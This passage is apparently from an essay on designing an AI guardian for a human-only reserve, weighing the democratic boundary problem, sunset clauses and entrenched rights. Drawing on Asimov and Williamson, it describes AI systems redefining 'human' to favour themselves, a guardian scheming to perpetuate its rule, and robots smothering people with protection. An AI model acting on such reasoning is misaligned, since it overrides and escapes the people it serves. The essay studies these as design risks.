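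In ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company wants to sell robots on Earth, where children, fools and criminals might give them orders. It builds a series of robots called George that can learn whose orders deserve obedience. George Ten discusses the problem with George Nine, and they advise the company to start with simple robot birds and insects so that people get used to robots. The company then puts both Georges into storage, where they go on talking whenever their power briefly rises.

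The Georges reason that a robot should obey an educated, principled and rational person before an ignorant and immoral one. Skin colour and disability have nothing to do with fitness to give orders, so they should make no difference, and neither should a metal body. The Georges are the most rational and principled individuals they know of, so they conclude that they are the humans who matter most and that the laws put them first. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), which treats the stories as tests of a design, quotes the crucial step, that robots should "disregard shape and form in judging between human beings".

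That step is also the best argument for letting the aunt come home, which makes it uncomfortable. A guardian told to ignore what she is made of would already accept one of the Georges' premises. Founders could keep the guardian from reaching the Georges' conclusion by adding that nobody's intelligence or virtue gives them a greater claim to protection.

*Robots and Empire* (1985) has a cruder example. The people of the planet Solaria have given their robots all three laws but told them that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. The robots can therefore kill visitors without breaking the first law. Other robots in the novel see the danger in such definitions and decide that "human" must mean every member of *Homo sapiens*. In a later novel, *Foundation and Earth*, the Solarians have redesigned themselves into a new species, hermaphrodites with new organs in their brains. Their robots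 still protect them and nobody else, because the robots' definition of "human" had little to do with being human.

Restarting a guardian's original version would not have prevented either outcome. The Georges' conclusion follows from their original task, so a fresh George given the same problem might reach it again. On Solaria, the fault is in the original definition, so a check against the original would preserve it. MacAskill's safeguard protects a guardian from drifting from its founders, but not from their mistakes or from conclusions nobody foresaw.

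The stories show that a rule can keep the same wording while the people it protects change completely. They are not evidence that real systems would behave like Asimov's robots. Asimov said that his laws had just enough ambiguity to give him plots, and robots that interpreted them sensibly would have made dull reading.

### People outside with no say

In March 1861, weeks before the American Civil War, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. Enslaved people, whom the 1861 proposal would have harmed most, had no vote on it. If it had been ratified and a guardian had enforced it, they and their descendants might never have been freed.

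Mistakes in applying a membership rule are hard to correct, because each person wrongly excluded becomes an outsider and those who remain have little reason to revisit the decision. Some may even benefit from it, for example by living in the excluded person's house.

Letting people vote on the rule raises the boundary problem, which the political scientist Frederick Whelan named in 1983. A vote needs an electorate, so a group cannot choose its electorate by voting unless it already has one. Suppose a reserve has 100 adults, of whom 60 are unenhanced and 40 enhanced, and someone proposes to expel the enhanced. Forty-five of the unenhanced are in favour and everyone else is against. If all the adults vote, the proposal fails by 55 to 45. If only the unenhanced vote, it passes by 45 to 15. Each result has majority support, so counting votes cannot show which electorate was right.

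The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that every people should decide for itself who belongs to it, however strange its criteria. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) describes Robert Dahl's reply. By Schumpeter's standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and the American South was democratic while it kept Black people from voting. Dahl thought this absurd. Democracy rests on people's equal worth, so some ways of choosing the electorate are undemocratic even if the voters approve of them.

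In a 2007 article, Robert Goodin started from a reason for holding votes at all, that anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. To avoid this circularity, Goodin would give a vote to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

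The principles that are fairest to the aunt would also give power to the outsiders the founders feared most. Goodin's principle would give her a vote on whether she may return, but it would also give a vote to every digital mind that might like to live in the reserve, and they could abolish the boundary at the first election. A narrower principle gives a say to everyone a state coerces, but a closed border coerces everyone it keeps out, so the result may be much the same.

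Song objects that an electorate that large, or one that changed with every decision, could not sustain the political equality and mutual concern that democracy needs. Song would instead include everyone in the state's territory. In the example, all 100 adults would then vote and the enhanced would stay. That rule protects the mother, who lives in the reserve, but not the aunt, whom the guardian already keeps out.

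A territorial electorate can also shrink by expelling some of its own members. Suppose 1,000 residents hold five votes, and each time two-thirds of those remaining expel the other third. About 132 people would be left, or about 35 if each majority were 51 per cent. Everyone still living in the territory would have a vote each time, and each expulsion would make the next vote a little easier to win.

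### Five remedies and their weaknesses

The founders could make the rule expire after a set period. KH considers 100 or 1,000 years in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*. MacAskill recommends that major new laws lapse unless people reauthorise them after, say, 20 years. Thomas Jefferson proposed 19 years, arguing that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". He took the number from mortality tables, which suggested that half of all living adults would die within that time. In a reserve where medicine had ended ageing and one adult in 2,000 died each year, the same calculation would keep a law in force for almost 1,400 years.

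Temporary rules can be easier to agree on. The countries that created Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill says the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

But the founders would have to decide what happens if nobody agrees on a new rule before the old one expires. If the boundary lapses, outsiders could remove it just by blocking the renewal, and a mind could number a million after twenty days of argument if it and all its copies copied themselves daily. If the old rule stays until residents replace it, the people it benefits could keep it by blocking any replacement. A long term also does nothing for people harmed early on, since a child wrongly expelled in the third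 year of a 100-year rule would wait 97 years for a review.

Rules with an end date may still become permanent, because of what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who are secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first term and halve that risk in each later one, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, they would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 terms. A guardian that wanted to keep its rule would have a century to raise residents who would vote to renew it.

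Requiring a large majority for amendments would make the rules harder to capture, but just as hard to correct. The requirement can also fail when it is most needed. In March 1933, the German parliament passed an act letting Hitler's government make laws without it. The act got the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change after the police had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. It was due to expire in April 1937, but a Nazi parliament renewed it that year and again in 1939.

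Founders could do better by making it easier to readmit a former resident than to change the definition of an unenhanced human. Readmission might need only a simple majority, while a change to the definition would need three-quarters. If the reserve never readmitted more people than had left, outsiders could not use the easier procedure to flood it.

The people whom the rule excludes could have a fixed share of the vote. Suppose former residents and children whom the guardian has turned away together hold 20 per cent, and any change needs two-thirds. A new exclusion that they all opposed would need 83 per cent of the residents' votes, while a correction that they all supported would need 58 per cent. Their share would stay the same however many of them there were, so copying would not increase it. But a superhuman mind might find it easier to influence a few thousand exiles living among outsiders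 than the residents themselves. The founders would also have to define who counts as excluded, which brings back part of the boundary problem.

Another possibility is to put only a few principles beyond amendment. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 did this, partly in response to the Nazi takeover in 1933. Its Article 79(3) forbids any majority to amend certain principles, including human dignity and democracy. But the text does not say when a human life begins to have dignity, so judges still had to decide whom the principle covered. In 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that it covered the unborn. The Basic Law also allows for its own replacement. Under Article 146, it will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt another constitution. A guardian's core clauses would have no such exit unless the founders wrote one.

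If the guardian could interpret the rule itself, it could settle the case of the child with three biological parents on the day she was born, without a vote that anyone might capture, but it would also have the same freedom that the Georges had. Some interpretation is unavoidable because, as Clarke points out, a term's meaning depends partly on the context in which someone reads it. Founders could require the guardian to publish its reasons, which would let residents see the meaning of "human" change but not stop it.

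### Protecting people whether or not they belong

These five remedies try to improve decisions about who belongs. The founders could also make bad decisions less harmful by requiring the guardian to protect everyone within its reach from death, injury, imprisonment and destitution, whatever their status. The membership rule would then decide only who may live in the reserve. Some democratic theorists take a similar position on the boundary problem, arguing that a group may choose its own members as long as it does not injure people outside it.

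American law made this separation in the nineteenth century. The Fourteenth Amendment gives some rights only to citizens, but it gives other rights, including the equal protection of the laws, to "any person". In the 1880s, Chinese immigrants could not become citizens. San Francisco refused permits to about 200 Chinese laundry owners while granting them to nearly all other applicants, and jailed a man known as Yick Wo for running his laundry without one. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court ordered his release because the city had treated him unequally. He did not have to prove that he belonged to the American people.

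A reserve with the same separation would make several errors cheaper:

| Error | If only members have protection | If every person has it |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian decides that the mother's implant disqualifies her | She may lose her home, her family and her safety | She loses her home and perhaps daily life with her family |
| The guardian reinterprets "human" as the Georges did | Residents could lose their lives | Residents could lose the territory |
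| The population evolves past a fixed definition | Everyone eventually loses protection | Everyone eventually has to move |
| Outsiders capture the power to amend membership | Residents could lose their lives | Residents have to share the territory or leave it |
| The guardian admits a dangerous mind | Residents are at risk | Residents are at the same risk |
| The guardian decides that the aunt is not a person | She has no protection | She has no protection |

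This separation also weakens the case for permanence. Founders might reasonably forbid all amendments if a single captured vote could lead to the death of everyone in the reserve. If the worst result of a captured vote were that residents lose their exclusive territory, the founders could let residents amend the membership rule and make only the protection permanent. The protection would have to include enough land and energy to live on, or newcomers could starve the residents without attacking them.

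Protection would not give anyone the right to return home. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer, had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years when he visited China in 1887 with an official certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was sailing back. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion in 1889, three years after it had protected Yick Wo. The aunt could likewise be safe outside the reserve and still be barred from returning.

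The words "person" and "harm" would need definitions too. A guardian could wrong the aunt by denying that she is a person, as Solaria's robots wrong visitors by denying that they are human. A definition broad enough to include her would also include any copies she made, so a duty to feed and house every person might have no limit. The founders could promise not to injure any mind but guarantee a living only to each lineage, to be shared among its copies. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots that must guard people from harm take away everything risky, until people have nothing left to do. A guardian like that would never let the uncle upload, so residents would need a right to refuse its protection.

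The guardian also cannot protect people in a place that someone else controls. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves indefinitely by building a treaty into all their military and police AIs, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify that they had done so. A reserve and its neighbours could use such a treaty to protect people who move between them. Its terms would be as hard to correct as any other permanent rule, so they should probably cover little beyond killing, imprisonment and the means to live.

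Making exclusion less harmful could also make it more common. Suppose that wrongly excluding someone does 100 units of harm and wrongly admitting a dangerous mind does 1,000. A guardian that minimises expected harm will exclude anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent. If protection reduces the harm of exclusion to 20, the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. The guardian would then exclude an applicant with a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, whom it would have admitted before. The founders could prevent this by fixing the standard of evidence for exclusion separately, so that the guardian could not lower it just because exclusion had become less harmful.
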